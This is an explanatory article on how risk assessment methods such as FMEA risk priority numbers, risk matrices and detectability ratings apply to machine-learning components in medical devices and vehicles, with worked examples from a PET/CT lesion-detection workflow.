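# Probability of failure, detectability and harm in risk assessment of machine-learning components in safety-critical software

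## Hazard, failure, harm and risk, and what changes when software is learned from data

In risk assessment, a manufacturer works out how a product could injure people, how likely that is and how serious the injury would be. Makers of medical devices, medicines and vehicles do this routinely for both hardware and software. Many of their products now contain a machine-learning component, which is a part of the software whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written as rules by a programmer. Such a component may mark suspicious areas on a mammogram or detect pedestrians in a car's camera image. The methods of risk assessment predate this technology, and engineers still disagree about how well they apply to it.

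### The vocabulary of risk

Most of the basic terms have settled definitions. The international standard ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (2019), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. For example, an uncovered blade in a drawer is a hazard even when nobody is near it. A hazardous situation begins when somebody reaches into the drawer, and harm occurs if the blade cuts them.

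Severity is how bad the harm would be. *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), the European Medicines Agency's edition of an international guideline for drug manufacturers, defines it as "a measure of the possible consequences of a hazard". Both documents define risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Because this is the probability of harm, not of failure, a component that fails every day may pose little risk if somebody always catches the failure, and even very rare failures may pose a large risk if nobody catches them. ISO requires manufacturers to set their own objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

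Definitions differ somewhat between industries, and one difference matters for learned software. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, limits hazards to those caused by "malfunctioning behaviour". *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) argues that this is too narrow. A driver may stop watching the road because the assistance system seems more capable than it is, and a dangerous situation can then develop without any part malfunctioning. The medical definition does not require a malfunction.

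### From a wrong output to an injury

Suppose a hospital uses a trained model to help read scans. A patient has a small tumour, but the model marks nothing on the image. The physician, who has come to rely on the marks, looks only briefly and reports the scan as clear. Treatment starts months later than it could have, after the tumour has grown.

The wrong output here is the unmarked scan. The hazardous situation is a patient with an untreated tumour whose physician believes there is none, and the harm is whatever damage the delay does. Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation* points out that wrong information cannot injure anybody directly and is one element in a chain of causes. Some companies therefore use the word hazard only for the last element before the hazardous situation, here the undetected cancer. Others use it for any outward behaviour of the device that contributes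 to harm, which includes the missing mark. Both usages distinguish the wrong output from the injury.

Under eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the online text of a US rule, the software supplies information about a lesion and the clinical user decides on diagnosis and patient management. The physician can therefore break this chain by reading the scan carefully, or complete it by trusting the software too much. When the US Food and Drug Administration moved a class of image-analysis software into a less strict category, it listed false positives, false negatives, misuse and device failure as risks that lead to delayed or inaccurate diagnosis, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*, a report from a radiology news site.

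### How a model learns, and two ways of being wrong

Salay and colleagues classify software components by how they are made. A person or a code generator implements a programmed component in a programming language, while a machine-learning component is a trained model. A similar idea is central to ISO/PAS 8800, the newer specification for AI in road vehicles. It describes an AI model as producing its inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge" (quoted in Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025, *What's Really Different with AI?*).

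In supervised learning, the most common form of training, developers collect examples together with the right answers, such as old scans on which experts have outlined every tumour. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. For each example, the training program computes the model's output, compares it with the experts' answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It goes through the examples many times. Developers then fix the parameters and test the model on examples they held back from training. They use the share of wrong answers on this test as an estimate of the model's error rate.

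The training examples limit how accurate that estimate can be. Salay and colleagues note that a training set is always incomplete, and that even a representative one may contain few of the cases that matter most for safety, because dangerous cases tend to be rare. A model may also overfit, learning incidental details of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere.

A model that reports whether something is present can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a report of something absent, such as a mark on healthy tissue, and a false negative is a failure to report something present, such as a tumour left unmarked. Developers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by adjusting how much evidence the model needs before it reports something. A single accuracy figure does not show what balance they chose, although the two kinds of error rarely matter equally. Burton (2022)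 argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that false negatives may be both more dangerous and harder for later processing steps to detect, so it can be right to accept some scattered false positives in exchange for fewer misses.

### What counts as a failure

A failure is an output that does not meet the component's requirements. For ordinary software, those requirements are written down, at least in principle. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, contrasts a function that computes tax deductions, whose description cites the relevant part of the US tax code, with one that returns the text spoken in an audio file. Everybody understands the purpose of the second function, but its description does not define when a transcript is correct. Developers use machine learning because they cannot specify such tasks, so they ask whether the model works well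 enough, on average, on test data.

Some of these tasks may be impossible to specify in full. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules only partly capture such categories and that people also need examples. Partial rules are still useful. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, software can discard any pedestrian detection above that height.

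"Well enough on average" is too loose for safety work, since it gives no way of telling whether a particular output was a failure. Burton uses a safety contract instead. It consists of assumptions A about the conditions of use and guarantees G about the output, and it requires the following of the machine-learning system M:

For every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

The guarantee need not require a perfect answer. The requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" must specify who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden behind other objects the system must detect them, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate before it does something unsafe. In Burton's worked example, the system must correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, with a detection rate and positional accuracy sufficient to avoid collisions.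 Engineers set N and the other values for the application, and the system fails whenever it does not meet the condition.

A detector can therefore miss a pedestrian in one image without failing as the contract defines failure, provided it recovers in time. Two teams could get very different totals from the same recording if one counted images the detector got wrong and the other counted broken guarantees. So any failure rate needs a definition of a failure and of a demand, which is one occasion on which the component must produce an output.

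More recent work makes the contract depend on the conditions of use. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide these conditions into situations. In their example, combining rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night gives eight situations. Each has its own guarantee about a stated kind of failure, such as a missed detection. The paper also distinguishes performance from reliability, which people often confuse. Performance is a score on the task, such as recall (the share of real pedestrians that the model finds), while reliability is the probability that the component behaves correctly in a given situation. A camera-based detector is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather, and a single overall figure can hide this.

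Anyone who uses contracts still has the hard task of showing that the guarantees are strong enough to keep road users safe and that the assumptions hold while the vehicle is driving. Burton calls for both arguments but develops neither in detail. If the guarantees are too weak, an output can satisfy the contract and still contribute to an injury.

### Burton's causal model

Safety engineers have long traced accidents back to a failure, the failure to an erroneous state inside the system, and that state to a fault. Burton adapts this scheme to trained models. Limits in the training data or the model's architecture produce an insufficiency, which is a standing weakness in the model. An input that exposes the weakness, called a triggering condition, causes an erroneous output. Most systems pass the output through post-processing, such as a plausibility check or a comparison with a second calculation.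 If this step does not sufficiently compensate for the error, the system may take an unsafe action. Burton reserves the term "safety-related failure" for errors that get through in this way, so it is narrower than "failure" meaning any wrong output.

In the missed-tumour example, the chain might start with the developers having few training scans of a certain kind of dense tissue. The model is therefore weak at finding tumours in such tissue, whether or not a patient with it ever comes to the hospital. When a patient with a tumour in such tissue is scanned, the model marks nothing. No automatic check flags the scan, and the physician relies on the model's result.

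Separating the links is useful because each needs a different remedy and a different measurement. For a pedestrian detector, Burton traces one group of false negatives to poor generalisation, which means the model does badly on inputs unlike its training examples. Better-balanced training data addresses this weakness directly, and comparison with data from other sensors can catch the resulting errors during driving. Some errors may have no such check during driving, and reducing them then depends entirely on work done before release. An insufficiency alone is also a poor measure of risk, which depends on how often triggering inputs occur and how the rest of the system handles the error.

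Burton leaves out faults in the computer that runs the model. Conventional functional safety covers those, and the car industry's standards divide the work similarly. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 covers systematic faults and random hardware faults, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies in systems with complex sensors such as cameras and radar, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI parts and works together with the other two. However, Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the safety analysis of the whole vehicle has already been done and gives no specific method for linking it to the analysis of the model.

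### Written code and trained models

If the tax function returns a wrong deduction, a programmer can step through it, find the line with the wrong rate and correct it. The programmer can also explain why the old output was wrong and which other outputs the change will affect. A programmer can't do this for the missed tumour, because the output depends on all the model's parameters together and no single one is wrong in the way that a tax rate is wrong. The largest models have trillions of parameters. Nolte and colleagues describe such a model as a black box in practice for the engineers who have to assess it.

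The usual remedy is to add examples and retrain, which can change much more than the case in question. Salay and colleagues write that even training again on the same data can produce a different model, and that two models that behave alike may differ greatly in structure. Engineers therefore cannot easily reuse an earlier safety assessment. Many established checks were also designed for code. Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 then listed for individual software units did not apply to a trained model at all. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) likewise consider assessment methods that rely on code or design documents to be ill-suited to components that learn from data.

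Some faults in machine learning can be traced to a specific place in the code. The program that trains the model is ordinary code, and it may contain a badly chosen learning rate or a missing layer. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, tested tools that look for such faults, using both planted and real ones. The best of the existing tools found 31% of the known faults on average, or 61% once the researchers also accepted alternative repairs that worked as well. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, reached 91%. Correcting a fault in the training program can improve the model as a whole, but a model trained by a correct program will still miss some tumours, and there may be no mistake in the program that explains those misses.

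The contrast between learned and hand-written software is easy to exaggerate. Salay and colleagues hold that a trained model fails as other software does, by giving an incorrect output for some input, and that only the causes are new. Kästner adds that complete specifications are rare in ordinary projects too, and that engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts. Nolte and colleagues trace much of the difficulty of automated driving to the open road, where developers cannot foresee every situation. A hand-written pedestrian detector would face the same problem. With a trained model, however, engineers can seldom argue from its inner workings that it will behave well, so they depend more on statistics about its outputs and on the system around it.

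### Three questions about a component

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For a component, the probability of harm depends on how often the component fails and whether somebody or something notices the failure in time. Severity is how bad the result is if nobody does. The definition of risk does not name detection, but EMA stresses that detection controls matter even in methods that do not rate detectability separately, because they can lower the probability that harm occurs. It is hardest to judge whether a failure will be noticed in time when the failure is silent, meaning that the output is wrong but comes without any warning sign.

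Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a widely used method in which engineers list the ways each part of a product or step of a process can fail, and rate each one for severity, occurrence and detectability. They traditionally multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number. FMEA came out of US military reliability work in the 1940s. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* names a 1949 document, MIL-P-1629, as its first formal description, and Vecchia, Sacchi and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, date its first use to the early 1940s.

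## How severity, probability and detectability are combined

### The risk priority number in a PET/CT workflow

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses a hospital example to show how an FMEA can include a trained model. A cancer patient has a PET/CT scan, which combines an image of where a radioactive tracer collects in the body with an X-ray image of the anatomy. Staff take the images and pass them to a model that marks suspected lesions. Physicians then interpret the result and decide on treatment, so the model never acts on the patient directly.

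The team scores every possible cause of failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence (O), severity (S) and lack of detectability (D), so a high D means that the failure is hard to notice. The risk priority number (RPN) is then:

RPN = O × S × D

The scales come from Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), which wrote them for radiotherapy. An occurrence score of 1 means failure in about 0.01% of cases, and a 10 means failure in more than 5%. A detectability score of 1 means that about 0.01% of failures go unnoticed, and a 10 means more than 20%. The severity scale runs from no effect to catastrophic.

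Mercolli and colleagues consider three causes of a faulty prediction. The first is a model that is not robust, so small changes in an image can disrupt its output. Their own model for outlining the liver on CT images did well on ordinary test images, but a barely visible perturbation made its outline clearly worse. They give this cause an occurrence of only 3, because ordinary image noise should affect a model less than a perturbation designed to disrupt it. Severity is 8, because a missed lesion could lead to the wrong treatment. Detectability is 10, because the team may decide on treatment without an experienced specialist reviewing the images again. The product is 3 × 8 × 10 = 240.

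Improper input, meaning data outside the range for which the model is valid, gets 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. Mercolli and colleagues expect the output to look wrong, so that somebody would notice. A hardware failure gets 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, because it is rare and almost impossible to miss, though it may delay treatment. They describe the scores as subjective and liable to vary widely, and warn that none of them should serve as a reference for a real FMEA.

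The first round of scoring leaves out any quality checks the clinic already has. The team draws a fault tree to see what such checks could achieve, starting from a bad outcome and working backwards to its causes. An "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an "and" gate joins causes that must all occur together. In the Bern workflow, the model can cause a wrong prescription only if its output is wrong and the physicians do not notice. Because of this "and" gate, the team may lower the detectability score in a second round.

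Mercolli and colleagues do not give the new score. If a clinic lowered the score from 10 to 2, the product would fall from 240 to 48. But a 2 on this scale means that physicians overlook only about 0.2% of faulty outputs, or one in 500. The fault tree shows only that a review could stop the error, so the clinic needs separate evidence that reviews stop 499 out of 500. Mercolli and colleagues also advise against relying on a single barrier.

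### Expected harm

With probabilities instead of scores, the calculation has a direct meaning:

expected harms = demands × probability of failure × (1 − detection probability) × probability that an undetected failure causes harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of hospitals runs a model on 20,000 scans a year. The model fails on 1% of them, staff notice 90% of the failures in time, and 10% of the unnoticed failures injure a patient:

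20,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2 harms a year

There are 200 failures, of which 20 go unnoticed and 2 cause harm. If the developers halve the failure rate, the expected number of harmful failures falls to 1. It also falls to 1 if the hospitals raise detection from 90% to 95%, because that five-point increase halves the share of failures that go unnoticed.

Each probability applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step, so the steps need not be independent for the multiplication to hold. However, changing one factor can change the others. Suppose retraining halves the failure rate to 0.5% but removes mainly the obvious errors, so that staff now notice only 80% of those that remain. The expected number of harms is then 20,000 × 0.005 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2, the same as before.

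The formula has no factor for severity, so each kind of harm needs its own calculation. EMA likewise notes that a quantitative estimate is useful for one particular consequence at a time. If 10% of the 20 unnoticed failures a year cause a harmful delay and 0.1% cause a death, there will be on average two harmful delays a year and one death every 50 years. Adding the two would require deciding how many delays are as bad as a death.

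The inputs are hard to obtain. Engineers dispute whether a software failure can have a probability at all, and one convention is to set it at 100%. Still, someone who disagrees with the result can say which of the four numbers is wrong and what evidence would correct it.

The same improvements lower the risk priority number much less than they lower expected harm. On the Task Group 100 scales, a 1% failure rate scores 8 and a 10% chance of a failure going unnoticed scores 7. With a severity of 8, the risk priority number is 448. Halving the failure rate lowers it by 13%, to 392, and halving the share of unnoticed failures lowers it by 14%, to 384. Either change halves expected harm.

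### Why multiplying scores goes wrong

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that scores for severity, occurrence and detectability are ordinal, which means that they only put things in order. An 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Addition requires equal distances between neighbouring values, and multiplication also requires a true zero. Celsius temperatures have equal distances but an arbitrary zero, so differences between them are meaningful, but 80 degrees is not twice as hot as 40. The three scores have neither property, so Wheeler calls their product nonsense.

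Multiplying the three scores can give very different risks the same number. In *Risk Analysis*, an MD+DI article for makers of medical devices, Youssef and Hyman point out that three five-point scales allow 125 combinations but only 30 distinct products. For example, if detectability is scored 5, a rare catastrophic failure (severity 5, probability 1) and a frequent trivial one (severity 1, probability 5) both score 25. For ten-point scales, Wheeler counts 1,000 combinations and 120 distinct products, with up to 24 combinations sharing one product.

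The Bern model's score of 240 is one of these shared values. Quality Digest (2020) compares two manufacturing failures that also score 240, both with an occurrence of 8. The first has a severity of 10 and a detectability score of 3, so inspectors catch almost all the defective parts, but a part that escapes can kill the customer. The second has a severity of 3 and a detectability score of 10, so inspectors hardly ever catch it before shipment, but at worst it annoys the customer.

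With fixed cut-offs, a severe failure can be classed as a lower risk than a minor one. In *A Hybrid Qualitative–Quantitative FMEA Model for Risk Management in Clinical Laboratory Automation*, a laboratory uses five-point scales and treats a product below 25 as low risk, which staff can manage under routine procedures. Misdiagnosis has a severity of 4. If it happens less than once in five years and gets the worst score for detectability, its product is 4 × 1 × 5 = 20, which is low risk. Extra workload has a severity of only 1, but with the highest scores for occurrence and detectability its product is 1 × 5 × 5 = 25, which is medium risk.

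The effect of changing one score also depends on the other two. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) gives the example of a failure with occurrence and detectability both scored 8, where one more point of severity adds 64 to the product. If occurrence and detectability were both 1, it would add 1. People often disagree by a point, so the ranking may depend on who did the scoring. AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide* tells clinics that two groups may well produce different analyses and that no perfect score exists. It suggests sorting the list once by the product and once by severity alone, so that severe failures with a low product are not overlooked.

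Adding the scores can work better than multiplying them if the scales are logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. The Task Group 100 occurrence scale is nearly logarithmic, since each step up to a score of 9 multiplies the frequency by 2 or 2.5. The detectability scale is less regular, since the step from 1 to 2 multiplies the share of unnoticed failures by 20 and the step from 8 to 9 by only 1.3. According to Ciani and colleagues, the 2018 edition of IEC 60812, the international standard for FMEA, offers the sum as an alternative for logarithmic scales. The sum can take every whole value from 3 to 30, but up to 75 combinations of scores can share one total.

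Ciani and colleagues compared several such formulas on a train's air-conditioning system. Every formula that removed one drawback introduced another, and they concluded that the traditional product is still suitable in many real cases. Wheeler, by contrast, would drop the multiplication at the design stage but keep the list of failures and the three separate ratings. Most of the thinking in an FMEA goes into the list, so a team loses little by giving up the product.

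### The Bern scores as probabilities

The Task Group 100 scales give percentages for occurrence and detectability, so readers can convert the Bern scores to percentages and check the ranking. The last column below is the product of the two percentages. The first three rows concern the model's step in the workflow, and the other three concern the physicians' interpretation.

| Cause | O × S × D | Occurs in | Goes unnoticed in | Unnoticed failures per million scans |
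|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust model | 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 | 0.05% | more than 20% | more than 100 |
| Improper input | 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 1 |
| Hardware failure | 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Faulty model output, at interpretation | 6 × 10 × 2 = 120 | up to 0.5% | 0.2% | up to 10 |
| Human error, at interpretation | 3 × 10 × 4 = 120 | 0.05% | 1% | 5 |
| Poor reading conditions, at interpretation | 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.4 |

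The first three causes rank in the same order by risk priority number and by number of unnoticed failures, but the gaps between them differ greatly. By the risk priority number, the non-robust model is 8 times as important as improper input and 48 times as important as a hardware failure. By the number of unnoticed failures, it is at least 100 times and 10,000 times as important, even without counting its higher severity. A clinic that divided its effort in proportion to the risk priority numbers would put far too much of it into hardware.

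Comparisons between the two steps are less certain. Poor reading conditions have a higher product than improper input (40 against 30) but lead to fewer unnoticed failures. The ranking is still right if a catastrophic outcome (severity 10) is more than two and a half times as bad as a limited injury (severity 5). Most people would agree that it is, but this can't be derived from the scores. The two causes that tie at 120 have the same severity, yet one may lead to twice as many unnoticed failures as the other.

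The scales are also too coarse at the top, where a trained model may well score. A detectability score of 10 covers any rate of unnoticed failures from 20% to 100%, so the non-robust model could produce from 100 to 500 unnoticed failures per million scans. A model that fails on 6% of scans and one that fails on 40% both get an occurrence score of 10, so replacing the worse model with the better one would not change the risk priority number.

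The translation assumes that the scores were right to begin with. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, tested this in a radiotherapy clinic where physicists check every treatment plan twice. Over 2,358 checks, the first check caught 8 dose calculation errors and the second caught 2 more. Suppose that N errors occurred and that each check catches the same share c of the errors that reach it. Then:

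N × c = 8 and (N − 8) × c = 2

so c = 1 − 2/8 = 75% and N is about 11. Errors therefore occurred in about 0.5% of plans, and about 6% of them (0.25 × 0.25) would get past both checks. A national expert group had estimated 0.15% and 2%.

Together, the clinic's figures imply about nine times as many undetected errors as the experts' figures do, but the product of the occurrence and detectability scores rises only from about 21 to 36. Only ten errors were recorded, and Kim and colleagues conclude that their data contradict the experts' figures for occurrence but not clearly those for detectability. The method also assumes that the second check is as careful as the first and does not tend to miss the same errors.

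The scores at this clinic also depended on what staff counted as a failure. Staff recorded every inaccurate outline of an organ, including trivial ones, and arrived at scores of 10 for both occurrence and detectability. The experts, who had a higher severity in mind, had given 6 and 5. The products of all three scores were similar, roughly 200 for the staff and 186 for the experts, because the trivial errors had a severity of only about 2. Kim and colleagues recommend setting the severity of a failure before counting how often it happens. The same applies to a lesion detector, whose failure rate could include every badly drawn outline or only missed tumours.

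### Risk matrices and the action-priority table

Many organisations look up the risk in a matrix instead of multiplying scores. The matrix is a table with frequency along one side and severity along the other, and each cell gives a priority such as low, medium or high. A mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Matrices can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Where frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless", because decisions based on them may be worse than random ones.

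For example, a matrix might have two levels each for probability and severity, divided at 0.5, with severity measured as a share of the worst possible loss. Hazard A has a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15, so its expected loss is 0.09. It rates as medium because its probability is above 0.5. Hazard B has a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35. Its expected loss is larger, at 0.14, but it rates as low because both values are below 0.5. Safety work tends to create this pattern, in which the more severe hazard is less probable, because organisations try hardest to make their worst accidents rare.

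Critics of risk matrices recommend different remedies. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment, with probability distributions to express the uncertainty. This would avoid the arithmetic problems, but it needs data that many teams do not have. Mercolli and colleagues say that FMEA relies on expert judgement because such data are lacking. Cox makes the milder recommendation of using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

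In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and its German counterpart, the VDA, merged their FMEA manuals. Suppliers to both American and European carmakers had previously used two sets of rating tables. The joint handbook contains revised scales for severity, occurrence and detection, and AIAG (2019) announced that an action-priority table would replace the risk priority number. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) also describes this change as a replacement.

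A team now looks up its three scores in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority. For a high priority, it must either improve the controls or document why the existing ones are adequate. For a medium priority it should do so, and for a low one it may. According to Quality Digest, severity has the most weight in the table, followed by occurrence and then detection, so the potentially fatal defect and the annoying one no longer rank equally. The old method also had a partial safeguard, which required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its three scores.

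The table also appears outside the joint handbook. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an American automotive standard for FMEA, introduces the method, and Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* presents it to drug manufacturers. Other fields still use the risk priority number, as the clinical laboratory does with its cut-off at 25.

Putting severity first can rank a cause that rarely goes unnoticed above one that does so far more often. Wheeler proposes a strict version, in which teams sort three-digit codes from highest to lowest, with severity as the first digit, occurrence as the second and detectability as the third. If the Bern team sorted its causes this way, miscommunication between physicians (severity 10, product 20) would come ahead of the non-robust model (severity 8, product 240). According to the scores, about 0.02 cases of miscommunication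 per million scans would go unnoticed, against more than 100 model failures. The action-priority table is less rigid, but it still gives detection the least weight. The non-robust model and improper input differ most in detection. Their occurrence differs by a factor of 2.5, while the share that goes unnoticed differs by a factor of at least 40. For learned components with silent failures, a team should therefore look at the detection rating separately, whatever priority the table assigns.

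### Whether detectability is a separate variable

ISO 14971 treats detection as part of the probability of harm. The accompanying guidance (ISO, 2020) has headings for probability and severity under risk estimation, but none for detectability.

EMA's text of ICH Q9(R1), the guideline for drug manufacturers, takes a middle position, stating that detectability also enters the estimate of risk "in some risk management tools". *Detectability in Risk Management is a “Sort of” “Sometimes” thing*, a practitioner's article, describes auditors who cited the guideline when they told companies to add detectability to their risk calculations, and objects that the guideline does not require this. FMEA is designed to show how and when people can detect a failure, while other tools usually include detection in the estimate of likelihood.

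The guideline is also inconsistent about what people are supposed to detect. Its glossary defines detectability as the ability to discover a hazard, but its description of risk analysis refers to detecting the harm. The difference matters because a physician who notices that a model failed to mark a tumour can still prevent the injury, but one who notices months later that the tumour has grown cannot undo the delay.

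Youssef and Hyman explain in MD+DI how the two approaches fit together. When a team adds detectability, "probability" means the probability of a hazardous condition before anybody detects it, rather than the probability of harm. Combining this figure with detectability gives the probability of harm again. They still prefer to keep the two factors separate, because a manufacturer can lower the risk either by preventing failures or by improving detection.

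Keeping probability of failure and detectability separate also shows how much safety depends on people checking a model's output. Consider two models that each process 20,000 scans a year. The first fails on 1% of scans, and staff catch 90% of the failures. The second fails on 0.1%, and staff catch none of the failures. If a tenth of the uncaught failures cause harm, each model leads to 2 harms a year, and a two-factor assessment, which uses only severity and probability of harm, would treat them as equal. But if staff come to trust the first model and stop checking it, its harms rise to 20 a year, while those of the second model stay at 2.

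Including detectability also has a danger. Youssef and Hyman warn manufacturers against leaving hazards in place on the assumption that clinical users will detect most of them. They note that a nurse with too many patients may miss a hazard or respond too late to an alarm. Good detection in the formula therefore means that somebody notices the failure and has the time and skill to prevent the harm.

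Some analysts leave detectability out for practical reasons. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* multiplies only severity and occurrence when nobody has evaluated detection, so its scores go up to 100 instead of 1,000 and need different cut-offs. *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.a* includes detectability in its ranking of routine tests for radiotherapy machines and compares that ranking with an analysis by O'Daniel that omits it. O'Daniel reasoned that staff cannot detect a failure if they do not perform the test for it. Both rankings of the daily tests put the constancy of the radiation output first and the positioning lasers second, and differ only in the order of the next two. This suggests that leaving out detectability made little difference here, although the two analyses also estimated occurrence and severity in different ways.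 Similar agreement is less likely for a list that mixes hardware failures, which are easy to notice, with model errors that give no warning.

### Counting detection twice

Since both conventions are in use, a team can easily count the same check twice. In the earlier example of 20,000 scans, staff catch 180 of the 200 failures a year. Suppose the manufacturer estimates its failure rate from customer complaints. Hospitals complain only about the failures that staff miss, so the manufacturer counts at most 20, a rate of 0.1% that already includes the effect of detection. If the team then multiplies this rate by 0.1 because staff catch 90% of failures, it expects 0.2 harms a year when the true figure is 2.

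The same mistake can arise within an FMEA. The Bern analysis lists the model's errors twice, first as a faulty prediction with a detectability score of 10 and later as a faulty output that physicians must interpret, with a score of 2. The score of 2 already reflects an assumption that the physicians catch nearly every error. If the team lowers the 10 in the second round because the same physicians review the output, both scores rely on one review. That is acceptable if readers treat the rows as two views of the same chain of events, but anyone who multiplies the two shares of unnoticed errors wrongly assumes a second, independent review.

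A team can avoid this by recording, next to each probability, the point in the workflow at which it applies and the checks already done by then. The rule of ignoring existing checks in the first round has the same purpose but is hard to follow completely. For example, Mercolli and colleagues give improper input a first-round detectability score of 3 because the output would look wrong, which already assumes that somebody checks the output.

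### What the main standards include

The documents that govern these industries differ in which variables they use and where they account for detection. The table also includes IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, and the European Union's AI Act.

| Document | Severity | Probability | Detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
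| ISO 14971, medical devices | Severity of the harm | Probability that the harm occurs | Part of the probability of harm | A risk that the manufacturer compares with its own criteria |
| ICH Q9(R1), medicines | Severity of the harm | Probability that the harm occurs | Separate in some tools, such as FMEA | A number, a description such as "high", or a relative score |
| ISO 26262, road vehicles | Severity of the injury | Exposure: how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous | Partly in controllability: whether the driver or others can avoid the harm | An integrity level from A to D, or ordinary quality management |
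| IEC 61508, electronic safety systems | Considered when engineers set the required integrity level | Probability of a dangerous failure on demand, or per hour | Diagnostic coverage: the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect | An integrity level from 1 to 4 |
| EU AI Act | Severity of the harm | Probability that harm occurs | Not in the definition of risk | No formula in the definition |

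The AI Act's definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has the same two parts as the medical one. But the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, and *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* observes that these require qualitative judgement, even though the definition seems to imply a calculation. There is no agreed scale for comparing the severity of unfair treatment with that of a broken leg.

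ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 treat the probability of failure differently, although they look similar. The car standard, ISO 26262, rates how dangerous a malfunction would be if it occurred, so the probability that the component fails is not an input to the rating. The resulting level determines how strict the development process must be. Under IEC 61508, engineers do estimate the probability of failure, and diagnostic coverage has the same role as the detection probability in the formula for expected harm. If automatic tests find 90% of dangerous failures, the remaining 10% are the dangerous undetected failures. These tests look for faults such as a broken sensor or corrupted memory. A trained model that misses a tumour may be running exactly as its developers built it, on hardware that passes every test, so high diagnostic coverage for the computer is little evidence that anyone will notice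 the model's errors.

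## How a wrong output leads to harm, and how severity is rated

Suppose a model checks CT scans for bleeding in the brain and misses one bleed. If researchers use the model to choose scans for an archive, the archive is one case short. If a radiologist reads every scan within minutes anyway, the miss probably changes nothing. But if a hospital uses the model to decide which scans to read first overnight, this scan may wait until morning, and the patient may die before then. The model and the error are the same in all three cases, so a team can only rate the error's severity for a particular use.

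### Why the same error can be trivial or fatal

The harm from a wrong output depends largely on the decision that follows it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) point out in *From model failure to system harm* that clinicians may recognise a false positive and correct it without consequence, or act on it with more imaging, a biopsy or treatment.

Whether a wrong output leads to harm also depends on how far the system acts on its own and how much time is left to correct it. A lesion detector only marks an image, and a physician who doubts the mark can look again the next day. An automated car turns its own outputs into braking and steering, often within a second or two.

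Misses are often worse than false alarms, but not always. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill them, while one that brakes when nothing is there risks a rear-end collision. With an automatic insulin pump, a false alarm can be worse. If the software wrongly reports high blood sugar, the pump may deliver an overdose that endangers the patient within hours, whereas the harm from missing a moderately high value usually develops more slowly.

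Severity scales describe only the injury, so before using one, a team has to work out what injury the wrong output could lead to. ISO's 2020 guidance for medical devices gives an example scale with five levels, from negligible (inconvenience or brief discomfort) to death. ISO 26262, the car standard, has four classes, from no injuries to life-threatening or fatal ones.

A wrong output can usually lead to several outcomes of different severity. An overlooked bleed may cause a headache, permanent disability or death. If the team rates only the worst outcome, nearly every diagnostic error gets the top score and the scale no longer separates them. If it rates only the most common outcome, the analysis leaves out the deaths. The team can avoid both problems by listing each outcome with its own severity and probability.

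### P1 and P2

In medical practice, teams often split the probability of harm into two parts, as ISO 14971 illustrates. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that this situation then leads to harm:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

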